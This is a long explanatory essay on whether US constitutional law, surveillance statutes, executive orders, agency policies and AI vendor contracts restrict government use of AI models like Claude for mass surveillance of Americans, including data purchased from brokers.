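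One appeals court has applied similar reasoning to surveillance of a whole city. In 2020, Baltimore police used planes to photograph most of the city during daylight. Each person appeared only as a dot, but analysts could follow a dot from a crime scene to a house and then identify the person from other records. In 2021 the Fourth Circuit held 8–7 that police carried out a search when they accessed the images, because the images let them deduce people's movements over time. This ruling is about as close as a court has come to treating analysis as the search. But a contractor had taken the images for the police, so the case does not settle what police could do with images a company took for its own customers.

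### What *Chatrie* does to the theory

*Chatrie* removed much of the need for an aggregation theory when the government compels a company to hand over phone locations, because Kagan did not make protection depend on the quantity of records. If two hours of records are protected, courts don't have to decide whether it takes seven days of records or twenty-eight to amount to a search.

The same reasoning could help the government with other kinds of data. If even a small search counts as a search, officials can argue that reading public posts is not one, even when they read a hundred million of them. *Chatrie* does little for the teacher in Columbus, because her profile contains no phone locations. She would still have to persuade a court to consider her records together, though earlier cases leave each one unprotected. The Supreme Court has never done that for such a mixture of records.

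The teacher's best argument from *Chatrie* is probably Kagan's "virtual panopticon" passage, about the power to look back at anyone's movements. A model that can answer questions about everyone's posts and purchases gives officials a similar power, perhaps a greater one. But Kagan had separate reasons to consider the location data private, so a lower court could accept everything she wrote and still rule against the teacher.

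### Screening 200 million people for 20,000 targets

Suppose an agency has a model screen the records of 200 million American adults to find the 20,000 who are planning violence. The model flags only 1% of the people who are not planning violence and misses only 1% of those who are.

The model would correctly flag 19,800 people and miss 200. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 199,980,000 adults, or 1,999,800 people. The agency would have a list of about 2.02 million people. Fewer than one in a hundred of them would be planning violence, even though the model was right 99% of the time, because there were so few real targets to find. If checking each name took an hour, a thousand investigators would need about a year.

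A second test with the same error rates would cut the list to about 39,600 people, roughly half of them real targets, if its errors were independent of the first test's. But a second model that read the same records would probably wrongly flag many of the same people, such as novelists researching bombs.

The agency could also tell the model to flag only people who are nearly certain to be targets. Lermen and colleagues estimated that, in matching accounts when only one in 10,000 has a match, a cautious system could still identify about 9% of the matches, with 90% of its answers correct. One in 10,000 is also the proportion of targets in this example, so the same rates would produce a list of 2,000 people, including 1,800 real targets, and miss the other 18,200 targets.

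That is a much better list, but the estimate depends on a false-alarm rate of about one in a million. The test included 5,000 accounts that had no match, too few to measure a rate that low. Someone can also check whether two accounts match, but it may take years to check a prediction such as who might become violent, if it can be checked at all.

Relying on a model's confidence is also risky. In the political study by Lee and colleagues, the guesses that the model rated most confident were the most accurate. But Just Security cites a study of five language models that found they overestimated their chance of being right by between 20% and 60%. Analysts may trust the output anyway, especially if they expect more blame for ignoring a correct warning than for acting on a false one. A wrongly flagged person could end up on a watchlist that is nearly impossible to challenge.

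A person on the list of 2.02 million is about 98 times as likely to be a target as the average adult, but the chance is still under 1%, far below the "fair probability" that a judge would need to issue a warrant, so the agency could not lawfully search someone's house merely because the model had flagged them.

But the numbers do not show that making the list was illegal. If going through the records was not a search, the Fourth Amendment does not require the list to be accurate. Even for searches and seizures, the success rate does not decide whether they are legal. In 1990 the Supreme Court upheld a sobriety checkpoint in Michigan where police had checked 126 vehicles and arrested two drivers. Ten years later it struck down drug checkpoints in Indianapolis, where about 9% of stops had led to an arrest, because their main purpose was ordinary crime control.

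## What the federal surveillance and privacy statutes forbid

A statute may forbid surveillance even where the Fourth Amendment does not apply. Congress has already banned one program that many people would call mass domestic surveillance, the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. That ban is the best precedent for the Pentagon's claim that such surveillance is illegal. But it limits what the government can demand from companies, so it doesn't apply when an agency buys records.

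### The phone records program

Beginning in 2006, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA court) ordered phone companies to give the NSA records of Americans' calls. The NSA collected them "on an ongoing daily basis", as Judge Gerard Lynch (2015) wrote in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper*. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said.

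Analysts started from a known phone number, called a seed, and moved outward in "hops", according to midpage's digest of *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper*. One hop found every number that had been in contact with the seed, and a second found every number in contact with those. If each person had called 100 numbers, with no overlap, one seed would lead to 10,000 numbers in two hops and a million in three.

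The government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let it demand "tangible things" relevant to a terrorism investigation. It conceded that most of the records were not directly relevant. According to the appeals court's summary, quoted by the law firm Steptoe, the government argued that all the records counted as relevant because the NSA might someday find something useful by sifting through them. The government could use the same argument to defend buying the location history of every phone in Ohio.

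The public learned of the program in June 2013, when The Guardian published an order that Snowden had leaked. It told Verizon to hand over call records every day, as ZwillGen recounts. The leak also made a lawsuit possible. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was a Verizon customer, so it could show that the NSA had its records. The challengers in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* had lost a few months earlier because they lacked that kind of proof. (James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, was the defendant in both cases.)

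On May 7, 2015, a federal appeals court in New York ruled unanimously for the ACLU, holding that Section 215 of the Patriot Act did not authorize the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. Judge Gerard Lynch called the government's reading of "relevant" in the statute "unprecedented and unwarranted", The Intercept (2015) reported. Because the court ruled on the statute, it did not decide whether the program violated the Fourth Amendment. It also declined to stop the collection immediately, since Section 215 was due to expire on June 1.

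Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act the next month. The Act required the government to base each demand for records on a "specific selection term", such as a person, an account or a device, so one order could no longer cover all of Verizon's customers. In a later opinion quoted by the blog emptywheel (2015), Lynch wrote that Congress had passed the law partly to prohibit bulk collection of phone metadata. Section 215 expired in 2020. The older power that replaced it is narrower still, because the government must have specific facts about the person whose records it wants.

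Orders aimed at particular people can still bring in a lot of data. In 2025, the government's FISA demands for business records produced 268,369 unique identifiers, such as phone numbers, up from 63,260 in 2024, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

The NSA can no longer get a FISA court order for a record of every call in Ohio. But if a broker offered it a similar file, the NSA could buy it without an order, so it would not have to name a person or an account. Writing for the privacy group EPIC, Jeramie Scott (2026) argues in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* that such purchases undermine the 2015 ban. He is right about the effect, since the government would again have a database covering people it has no reason to suspect. But a court applying the ban would probably ask which legal power the NSA had used, and a purchase uses none of the powers that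 Congress restricted.

### FISA and the meaning of electronic surveillance

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, after a Senate investigation revealed that intelligence agencies had spied on civil rights leaders and opponents of the Vietnam War. FISA regulates how the federal government gathers foreign intelligence inside the United States. To tap a person's phone for this purpose, the government ordinarily has to show the FISA court probable cause to believe that the person is a foreign power or its agent and that they use that phone.

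In 2025 the government had about 606 targets under these rules and similar ones for Americans abroad, and 49 of them were US persons. The court sometimes rejects applications. In January 2025 it rejected one from the FBI because the bureau had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using each of the places or facilities the bureau wanted to monitor.

FISA makes it a crime for an official to intentionally conduct electronic surveillance that no statute authorizes. If the Pentagon had asked Claude to listen to everyone's phone calls, its officials' claim that mass surveillance is illegal would have been correct.

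FISA's definition of electronic surveillance probably does not cover buying a file of last year's phone locations. The definition mainly covers using a surveillance device to acquire communications. It also covers using a device to monitor people for other information, if they reasonably expect privacy and the police would need a warrant. *Chatrie* makes it easier to argue that people reasonably expect privacy in their phone's location, but an agency that buys such a file has not obviously used a surveillance device.

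### One record's route around the Electronic Communications Privacy Act

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 (ECPA) gave people some of the protection the Supreme Court had refused them in *Smith v. Maryland*. Police now need a court order to use a pen register, but to get one, a prosecutor only has to certify that the information is relevant to an investigation. ECPA also requires police to get a court order to listen to calls as they happen, and that order is much harder to get.

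The Stored Communications Act, another part of ECPA, covers messages and records that companies already have. Phone companies, messaging services, social media platforms and companies that store or process other people's data generally may not volunteer their customers' messages, or records about those customers, to the government. The government needs a warrant, a court order or a subpoena, depending on what it wants. EPIC's *Joint Comment Regarding OMB's Request for Information*, written with the Brennan Center and other groups, explains how agencies get around this requirement by buying data from brokers.

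An internet provider might have a record showing that someone's home connection in Dayton, Ohio, reached an addiction clinic's website at 11:40 on a Tuesday night. If the Defense Intelligence Agency asks for that record, the provider must refuse unless the agency presents the required legal papers. The provider can't sell the record to the agency either, because a sale is also a voluntary disclosure.

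But ECPA lets the provider sell the record to a data broker, because a broker is not part of the government. The broker can then sell it to the Defense Intelligence Agency, because a typical broker is not a communications provider and ECPA does not bind it. The agency gets the record it couldn't get from the provider, without a judge seeing a request for it.

The government generally cannot buy the contents of emails through a broker, because ECPA also stops providers from giving them to private buyers without consent. A separate communications law restricts what phone carriers may do with customers' locations. A provider also may not "knowingly" give customer records to the government, so it could be breaking the law if it knew that the broker was only a go-between. That knowledge would be hard to prove if the data had passed through several companies.

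App data can often reach the government even more easily. EPIC points out that ECPA does not cover many app developers, so the developer of the Tulsa woman's weather app may have been free to sell her location directly to the government. Congress passed ECPA two decades before the iPhone, mainly with phone companies and early email services in mind.

EPIC and the other groups argue that these purchases defeat the purpose of ECPA, because Congress had already weighed the government's needs against people's privacy and decided to require legal process. That is a good argument for changing ECPA, but it is less likely to persuade a judge to apply the law to brokers, since Congress specified which companies it covers.

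### The Privacy Act and lists of protesters

The Privacy Act of 1974 applies to records that federal agencies keep about US citizens and permanent residents, whether the agencies bought the records, demanded them or collected them some other way. It is therefore the statute most relevant to what agencies do with data after they buy it.

Under the Privacy Act, an agency may generally keep only information that is relevant and necessary to its work. It must publish a notice describing each system of records, and it needs a person's consent to share their record with another agency unless an exception applies. The "routine use" exception lets an agency share records for purposes it has announced in advance, if those purposes are compatible with the reason it collected the records.

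The Act also generally forbids agencies to keep records describing how people exercise their First Amendment rights. Suppose the Pentagon bought phone locations for Denver and had a model produce a named list of everyone who attended a protest. The list would be a record of people exercising their right to assemble, so the Pentagon could keep it only if Congress had authorized it, the people on it had agreed, or keeping it was part of an authorized law enforcement activity. This is probably the best statutory argument against such a list, and it doesn't depend on whether buying the data was a search.

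The rule protects people less if courts read the law enforcement exception broadly. An agency could say it was investigating threats of violence at the protest, and a judge would then have to decide how closely the list was connected to that investigation.

Many of the Act's other requirements apply only if the agency retrieves records by a person's name or another personal identifier. An official who draws a line around a mosque on a map is searching by place, so the agency could argue that those requirements do not apply. It could also argue that a database on a vendor's servers is not its own. The agency can also exempt many law enforcement and classified files from parts of the Act, but not from the First Amendment rule. Hannah Bloch-Wehba argues in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3* (2026) that the Act urgently needs wider coverage and independent oversight.

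Oversight is needed because purchased location data has already been misused. EPIC notes that Homeland Security's inspector general reviewed the department's use of such data and found, among other things, that a CBP employee had used it to track coworkers. The Privacy Act lets people sue over some violations, but they first have to learn of the violation, and to get damages they must show that the agency acted intentionally or willfully and caused actual harm.

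### The Posse Comitatus Act

Since 1878, the Posse Comitatus Act has made it a crime to use the military to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The penalty is up to two years in prison. Soldiers generally may not search homes or arrest people on behalf of the police, so the Pentagon could not send troops to arrest the people on the Denver list unless an exception applied.

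The Act is less likely to bar the military from making the list. The Act regulates law enforcement, and a military analyst who studies phone locations to find foreign spies is doing intelligence work. A separate statute lets the military give civilian police information it collected during its normal operations. The Act would be a bigger obstacle if ICE asked military analysts to find particular people for it to arrest, because the analysts would then be helping to enforce immigration law. Even then, courts might consider the help too indirect to violate the Act.

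The Act also names only the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force. It does not name the NSA or the Defense Intelligence Agency, although many service members work for them. It also does not apply to the FBI or ICE, which are civilian agencies.

The law may do little about military surveillance that stops short of enforcement. During the Vietnam War, people who believed the Army was watching them sued over its domestic intelligence program, saying it discouraged them from speaking freely. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court dismissed the case 5–4 because the plaintiffs had not shown a specific enough harm. It did not decide whether the surveillance was lawful.

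### How Section 702 collects Americans' messages

Congress added Section 702 to FISA in 2008. It lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad with help from American companies, without a separate court order for each target. Instead, the FISA court approves the program's rules for up to a year at a time, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains.

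Suppose the NSA believes that an engineer in Karachi has information about a weapons program. It gives his email address to his American email provider, which must hand over his messages. If he writes to a cousin in Chicago, the NSA gets both sides of their correspondence. Obtaining the cousin's messages this way is called incidental collection. The government may not target the engineer in order to read the cousin's email, but it may keep and use the cousin's messages under court-approved rules.

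An agency can later use the cousin's name or email address to search, or "query", the messages it holds. The search retrieves no new messages from the provider, and Section 702 does not require a warrant for it. Critics call this a "backdoor search" because the government would ordinarily need a court order based on probable cause to collect the cousin's email directly.

The program had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 in 2024. The FBI used 7,413 search terms associated with US persons, up from 5,518. The Record reports that the number was 2,964,643 in 2021. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together used or approved another 7,724 such terms in 2025 for searches that could retrieve the contents of messages. The NSA also ran 8,328 searches for Americans that covered only metadata.

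One person may account for ten terms, including a passport number and several email addresses, so the number of terms isn't the number of people searched for. If any search in a batch is for a US person, the FBI counts every search in that batch as one for a US person. The figures also don't show how many Americans' messages are in the databases. The FBI receives data on only about 3% of the program's targets, and The Record reports that just 28% of the FBI's searches returned anything in 2025.

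Much of the decline in FBI searches came after the bureau tightened its rules following years of improper searches, including some related to the 2020 George Floyd protests. In 2024 Congress wrote many of these changes into law. FBI staff must now write a justification and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before searching for information about an American. They may no longer run searches solely to find evidence of a crime, except to meet legal duties to produce evidence or to help prevent death or serious injury. But the same law expanded the range of companies that the government can compel to help with Section 702 surveillance, as Elizabeth Goitein (2026) of the Brennan Center told Congress.

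Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, and Congress is still debating whether to renew it. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), collection continues because the law lets the government finish out the court's latest one-year approval, which the Brennan Center calculates will run until March 17, 2027.

Sections 703 and 704 of FISA, which required the government to get an individual court order before targeting a US person abroad, expired with Section 702. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) notes that the entire part of the law containing these sections is gone. A US citizen living in Paris now has to rely more on the Fourth Amendment and on the government's own rules.

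### Whether a search for an American needs a warrant

The main court case involves Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent resident whom the FBI arrested in 2011 as he was boarding a flight to Turkey. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists. The government revealed only after his sentencing that some of its evidence came from surveillance under Section 702. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) describes what happened next.

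In 2019 the federal appeals court in New York held that the government had not needed a warrant to collect Agron Hasbajrami's messages with foreign targets. It was more troubled by the later searches, and thought that storing so many messages for domestic investigators to search made the program "look more like a dragnet". But it had too little information about any searches in his case to rule on them, so it sent the case back to the lower court.

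In early 2025 the trial court became the first to hold that such searches generally require a warrant. The government argued that a foreign intelligence exception applied, but the judge noted that agents had searched over many months and had time to ask for a warrant. She still allowed the evidence because the agents had followed court-approved rules and could not have known in 2011 that they needed a warrant.

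The FISA court had reached the opposite conclusion in 2024. The appeals court heard arguments in Hasbajrami's case again on April 28, 2026, according to the ACLU (2026), and does not appear to have ruled yet. The Congressional Research Service expects that the FISA court could continue to approve searches without warrants even if the appeals court agrees with the trial judge. Federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont could then exclude evidence from those searches.

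When the FISA court renewed the program on March 17, 2026, the judge objected to tools that let analysts filter the messages they already have, The American Prospect (2026) reported, citing The New York Times. The FBI and NSA use these filters to find information about people who have communicated with foreign targets. The advocacy group Demand Progress says the government did not preserve an audit trail for these searches, so nobody may ever know exactly what analysts did.

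The government has not published the ruling. The 2024 law set a 180-day deadline for reviewing important FISA court opinions for release, and for this ruling that deadline would have passed in mid-September. Jake Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, argues that the government is breaking the law by withholding it.

If analysts used filters without recording them as searches, the official count of 7,413 for the FBI could be too low. Goitein makes a similar point about the bureau's failure to track all its searches. Language models could make this problem worse. The rules on searching for Americans are written for searches that use a term, such as a name or phone number. An analyst could instead ask a model to read a collection of messages and pick out the Americans who seem sympathetic to a foreign group. It's unclear whether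 this would count as one search, thousands, or no search for a US person. The same question would have come up if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's offer to let the NSA use Claude on FISA material.

### Why people disagree about calling it mass surveillance

The government does not consider Section 702 mass domestic surveillance, because the government chooses each target individually and may choose only foreigners abroad. ODNI maintains that Section 702 does not permit bulk collection. House Intelligence Committee Democrats similarly point out that the program captures information about an American only if one of its roughly 350,000 targets is talking to or about that person.

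This program differs from the one that collected phone records from Verizon because nearly everyone makes phone calls, but most Americans never write to a foreign intelligence target. The FISA court also checks the program's rules. In February 2025 it refused to approve collection about drug trafficking until the NSA and CIA adopted stricter wording to protect US persons, which they did by April. The program is also useful. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that, by the government's count, over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on it.

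Critics look instead at whose messages end up in the databases. The Electronic Frontier Foundation calls Section 702 a "warrantless mass spying power" in a post that appears on Techdirt's *section 702* page. If each of the roughly 350,000 targets had exchanged messages with just one American, and a different one in each case, the government would have messages from about 350,000 Americans without having needed a reason to suspect any of them.

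Surveillance under Section 702 counts as mass domestic surveillance if the term means collecting information about many people in the United States without individual suspicion, but not if it means deliberately targeting them. A government lawyer using the second definition could therefore say that the law forbids mass surveillance of Americans, even though the FBI searches for Americans' messages without a warrant.

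The FISA court reviews the rules for Section 702 surveillance, and the government produces an annual count of searches. But an agency that buys phone location data doesn't need the court's approval, even though the data may cover far more Americans. The table compares how the main statutes treat different types of data.

| Type of data | Governing statute | Warrant or order needed | Effect of purchase |
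|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of calls and emails | FISA or ECPA | Usually a warrant or an individual court order | Providers generally cannot sell contents without consent |
| Call and internet connection records | ECPA, or FISA for intelligence | Subpoena or court order | Providers cannot sell to an agency, but brokers can |
| Phone locations from apps | Often none | Usually a warrant if the government compels disclosure, after *Chatrie* | Agencies buy without a warrant; the Supreme Court has not ruled on this |
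| Americans' messages collected under Section 702 | FISA | Yearly court approval of the program; courts disagree on whether searches need a warrant | None, since providers are compelled to hand them over |
| Records an agency already has | Privacy Act | None, but the Act limits keeping and sharing | The same limits and exceptions apply to purchased records |

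## The rules the Pentagon and intelligence agencies set for themselves

During the Vietnam War, the Army ran a domestic intelligence program whose roughly 1,500 agents watched and infiltrated civil rights organizations, antiwar demonstrations and women's liberation groups, as Just Security recounts. Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence officer, exposed the program in a magazine article in 1970. Senators held hearings, and in 1971 the Pentagon issued a directive limiting what the military could collect about civilians with no connection to it. The program ended without a court order or new statute.

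Michael was presumably referring partly to rules like this when he said that Pentagon policy already barred mass surveillance of Americans. They go further than most of the law in one respect, because they cover how agencies search and keep data they have already bought. But the executive branch wrote these rules and can change them.

### Executive Order 12333

The most important of these rules is Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan signed on December 4, 1981. President George W. Bush amended it in 2003, 2004 and 2008, according to a copy in NSA training materials. The order assigns each intelligence agency its missions. The Pentagon's agencies mainly gather foreign intelligence and do counterintelligence. Foreign intelligence includes information about foreign governments and about international terrorists and drug traffickers. Counterintelligence means finding and stopping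 foreign spies.

The order lets these agencies collect information about US persons only in certain categories, and only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. It also bars agencies other than the FBI from gathering foreign intelligence inside the United States "for the purpose of" learning about the domestic activities of US persons.

That rule would stop the Defense Intelligence Agency from buying location data from phones in Denver to find out who goes to which church. It might not stop the agency from buying the same data to look for foreign spies. The agency would still get the information about churchgoing, but it could say that it bought the data for another reason.

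### What the Pentagon's manual allows

The Pentagon first published its procedures under the order in 1982 and updated them in August 2016 (Pellerin, 2016, *DoD Releases Update of Manual Governing Defense Intelligence Activities*). The current version, DoD Manual 5240.01, applies to the Pentagon's intelligence components, not the whole military.

Under the manual, an intelligence component may deliberately collect information about a US person only if the information fits a permitted category and the component reasonably believes it is necessary for an authorized mission. The component must presume that anyone in the United States is a US person unless it has specific evidence otherwise, so it could not treat Denver's phones as foreign just because the file has no names.

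Purchased data easily fits a permitted category, because publicly available information is one of them. The manual defines this to include anything the public can get "by subscription or purchase", and the intelligence agencies' joint policy on commercial data uses the same definition. When an agency buys a broker's file of phone locations, most of the protection therefore comes from the requirement that the agency need the file for a mission.

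The 2016 update closed one loophole. Under the earlier procedures, an agency "collected" information only when an official accepted it for use, so the agency could store a file for years without officially having collected it. Collection now happens "upon receipt", so the protections apply as soon as the data arrives (Department of Defense, 2016).

After that, the agency generally has up to five years to decide whether it may keep information about US persons permanently, and it can extend the deadline. Its searches must be relevant to its mission, and analysts must try to avoid turning up irrelevant information about US persons. They must also document why they are searching unevaluated data for US persons. If a collection raises special concerns because of the amount or sensitivity of the information about US persons, the head of the agency or a delegate must approve it. None of these steps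 requires a judge's approval or any suspicion of the people whose information is collected.

The manual also forbids the agencies from collecting or keeping information about US persons solely to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects. This is the clearest rule against using a model to list everyone at a protest in Denver. But it applies only when such monitoring is the sole purpose, and an official who believed that a foreign government was encouraging the protest would have another reason for making the list.

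### When purchased data counts as sensitive

In May 2024 ODNI issued the *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information*, which applies to all the intelligence agencies, and later reissued it as a formal memorandum. The framework sets general principles for all commercially available data and stricter requirements for data it classes as sensitive.

Data is sensitive if an agency pays for it, or gets a free trial of something it would normally pay for, and expects it to contain a "substantial volume" of information identifying US persons. Data acquired either way is also sensitive if the agency expects it to contain more than a trivial amount of information about identifiable US persons' politics, religion, health or finances. The same low threshold applies to data that reveals a person's routine over time, helps predict what they will do, or shows them exercising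 rights such as freedom of assembly.

A year of phone locations in Denver would almost certainly qualify. The policy's example of identifying information is long-term location data from a phone that someone could match to a person.

Before buying sensitive data, an agency must identify the mission it would serve and have its own lawyers confirm that the purchase is legal. It must also assess the privacy risks and try to find out where the data came from. It must then decide whether the data's value "likely outweighs" the risks it cannot reduce. The head of the agency gives final approval or delegates the decision to someone senior enough. In an emergency, the agency can buy the data first and do the analysis later.

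The policy is much less strict about what happens next. An agency that decides it needs more protection must adopt at least one of eight kinds of safeguards or something similar. One option is to require a senior official's written approval for searches likely to return a lot of information about US persons. Another is to require such approval for data mining, which roughly means looking for patterns that suggest terrorism or crime rather than for a particular person. An agency that chose this safeguard would need approval before asking a model to find likely attackers among 200 million adults. But the eighth option includes "training", so another agency could arguably comply by giving its analysts a course.

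In Just Security, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center objects that the policy leaves each agency to decide what counts as a "substantial volume" of information or a "pattern of life", and which safeguards it needs. She also faults the policy for not naming location tracking as a sensitive category. The second objection is a little harsh, given the example about phone locations, but the first is right. The policy doesn't specify, for example, whether 40,000 Americans' phones in a worldwide file of 50 million would be a substantial volume. As a modest check, an agency that decides data isn't sensitive has to explain its decision to ODNI if it knows that another agency decided the opposite.

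Patel also points out that the policy doesn't consider how language models could weaken its safeguards. For example, the policy lists masking names as an option, but this protects people less when an AI agent can often identify a phone's owner for a couple of dollars.

The rules for sensitive data also don't cover what an agency collects for free from the open web. An agency could have a model read a million people's public posts and guess their politics, and those rules wouldn't apply, although the Pentagon's own agencies would still have to follow its manual. This may matter a good deal, since Michael complained that Anthropic would not allow bulk collection of public information.

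ODNI amended the policy on February 6, 2025, less than three weeks after Trump returned to office. AI Analytics describes the amendment as technical, and it seems to have changed little. Space Force rules based on the amended policy list "sex" as a sensitive trait where the earlier text has "gender identity", but the tests for sensitive data are otherwise nearly identical.

### How the Space Force applies the policy

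The U.S. Space Force's *Headquarters Space Force Guidance Memorandum on Proper Use of Commercially Available Information* (2026) shows that an agency can make these rules much stricter. It sorts data into five levels of sensitivity. General location data from inside the United States is "moderately sensitive", and precise location data is "highly sensitive". Medical records, financial records and data that tracks people persistently are "extremely sensitive".

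Only analysts approved by name could have access to the Denver file. They would need a written plan for using the data and advance approval for their searches. Lawyers and civil liberties officers would review what they wanted to share. These safeguards address much of Patel's criticism, but only for one small military service. ODNI's policy does not require the NSA or the Defense Intelligence Agency to adopt them.

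The Space Force issued its memorandum on May 7, 2026, two years after ODNI's original policy, and gave its units another nine months to comply. The Air Force had issued its version in September 2024, according to its *Headquarters Air Force Guidance Memorandum Establishing Proper Use of Commercially Available Information* (2025). Space Force units can request waivers from the office that manages the policy. They have few civil liberties officers to consult, according to the Space Force memorandum.

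Both memorandums apply only to intelligence work. The Space Force expects further guidance for the whole Pentagon, which could fill that gap. Special Operations Command, which bought the phone-tracking tool Locate X, is not on the list of agencies that received ODNI's policy.

### The memorandum that replaced Biden's AI rules

In October 2024 the Biden administration added rules specific to AI. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) prohibited agencies from using AI to profile or track people based solely on their exercise of constitutional rights. The accompanying presidential memorandum called for safeguards such as testing for privacy risks. The Brennan Center noted that agencies could waive these safeguards if following them would "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Patel considered the rules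 an important step forward, but thought they gave agencies too much discretion and relied almost entirely on internal oversight.

Trump rescinded them on June 5, 2026, about three months after the Anthropic ban. The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is mostly about adopting AI faster. It directs national security agencies to make sure no company can stop them from using an AI system the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

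The memorandum does bar agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". It also requires their use of AI to be consistent with the Constitution and with laws protecting Americans' privacy, and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for ensuring this. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls these assurances "lip service".

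EPIC is mostly right, because a ban on unlawful surveillance gives the Pentagon's lawyers no reason to change their minds about what is lawful. The word "unauthorized" could also cover a search that breaks the Pentagon's manual without breaking any law, though the manual already prohibited such a search.

The details were supposed to come in a separate policy on governing AI in national security systems, due within 90 days, by September 3, 2026. Three months after that deadline, the policy does not appear to be public. The White House may have missed the deadline or issued the policy without publishing it. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex. So the public does not know whether the policy exists, what it says about Americans' data if it does, or whether anything has replaced Biden's ban on using AI to track people for exercising their rights.

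The one clue in the memorandum is that the policy should match the White House's AI rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. Those rules let an agency's chief AI officer waive required safeguards. The Department of Homeland Security has since gone further. Under a directive it updated in October, its chief AI officer can waive any of the directive's requirements, including its list of prohibited uses, according to *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026).

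### Do missions confine the military?

Loren Voss, a former military intelligence officer, argues that the military's missions limit what it can do with data about Americans, and that it can't collect data simply because the data is for sale. Owen Daniels also pointed to existing restrictions and thought it unlikely that the Pentagon wanted Claude for mass surveillance. But he told Nazzaro that the dispute reflected a larger concern about AI's ability to combine data, including to build profiles of American consumers.

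Their argument works well when there is no foreign connection. Suppose a Navy intelligence analyst wanted to know who in San Diego had attended meetings about rent control. No military intelligence mission would cover that, and the analyst's colleagues would have to report it. This also supports Michael's remark that the Pentagon is "not the FBI".

But a mission limits the reasons for collecting data more than the amount. Foreign spies live among millions of other people, so an agency could claim that it needs data from every phone in San Diego to find the few that belong to spies. The NSA used a similar argument to collect everyone's phone records for years before an appeals court rejected it. With purchased data, the agency's own lawyers would decide whether the whole file was "necessary".

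Patel worries most that officials can stretch what counts as a foreign connection. She cites National Security Presidential Memorandum 7, which Trump issued in 2025 with the stated aim of combating domestic terrorism. She says it is broad enough to let the government target American groups for opposing the administration, and that it calls for investigating nonprofits and their funders under the law on foreign agents. The administration has also designated foreign organizations as terrorist groups, including alleged antifa affiliates in Europe.

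Suppose the government designates a group in Hamburg as a terrorist organization, and an antifascist group in Portland, Oregon, once held an online fundraiser with it. An official could describe the Portland group as a possible link to international terrorism, which is a proper subject for foreign intelligence. An agency might then buy phone location data to see who attends the group's meetings, and use a model to look for people with similar habits. Each step would formally have a foreign intelligence purpose, although nearly everyone affected would be an American involved in local politics.

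Patel does not show that the Pentagon has done anything like this, and she acknowledges that the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security have so far led the administration's efforts against its opponents. She notes that Trump sent more than 8,000 National Guard troops and Marines to six American cities in 2025 to police protests. The deployments suggest he is willing to involve the military in domestic disputes, but they are not evidence of surveillance.

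There is better evidence that the rules can fail. In 2005 NBC News obtained part of TALON, a Pentagon database meant for possible threats to military sites, and found reports on antiwar meetings, including one at a Quaker meeting house in Florida. Executive Order 12333 and the Pentagon's procedures were both in force at the time. The Pentagon shut the database down in 2007, after the disclosure caused a public outcry.

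### Who can enforce or change the rules

A person whose phone was in the Denver file could not sue the Pentagon just for breaking its own manual. Both Executive Order 12333 and the June memorandum say that they create no rights anyone can enforce in court. She would need to show that the Pentagon had also violated the Constitution or a statute.

Enforcement is therefore mostly up to people inside the government, such as commanders, agency lawyers and inspectors general. They take this somewhat seriously. The NSA, for example, trains its staff on the executive order and on how to report "questionable intelligence activities". Congress can also object, but only to practices it knows about. Its intelligence committees can demand information, and individual senators can hold up nominations, as Wyden did over the NSA's purchases.

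The same officials can also change the rules. The director of national intelligence can rewrite the policy on commercial data, and ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Memorandums* page says that its policies are "under review for compliance with Executive direction". The defense secretary can revise the Pentagon's manual if the attorney general approves. The president can replace an executive order by signing another, as Trump replaced Biden's AI memorandum.

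A president may be able to change these rules without signing anything. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who had read classified Justice Department opinions on surveillance, disclosed the department's view that a president who departs from an executive order has modified or waived it rather than violated it. On that view, a president could secretly authorize the Pentagon to ignore Executive Order 12333 while the published text stayed the same. Congress could prevent this by putting the order's limits into a statute.

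## Limits written into AI companies' contracts

The Pentagon can rewrite its own manual, but it usually needs a company's agreement to change a contract with that company. A contract can also forbid something the law allows. Anthropic wanted its contract to forbid mass surveillance of Americans, and OpenAI says its contract does.

Contractors routinely restrict the government's use of their products, as Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, points out in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). When an agency buys ordinary commercial software, it starts from the seller's standard terms. The Pentagon's 2025 awards to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI were "other transactions", a flexible type of agreement that is exempt from the main federal purchasing rules, and their terms were whatever the Pentagon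 and each company negotiated.

### Anthropic's exception and OpenAI's first agreement

Anthropic wanted its contract to prohibit some lawful uses of Claude. The Pentagon could not, for example, have used Claude to analyze the locations of every phone in Denver, even if Pentagon lawyers had approved.

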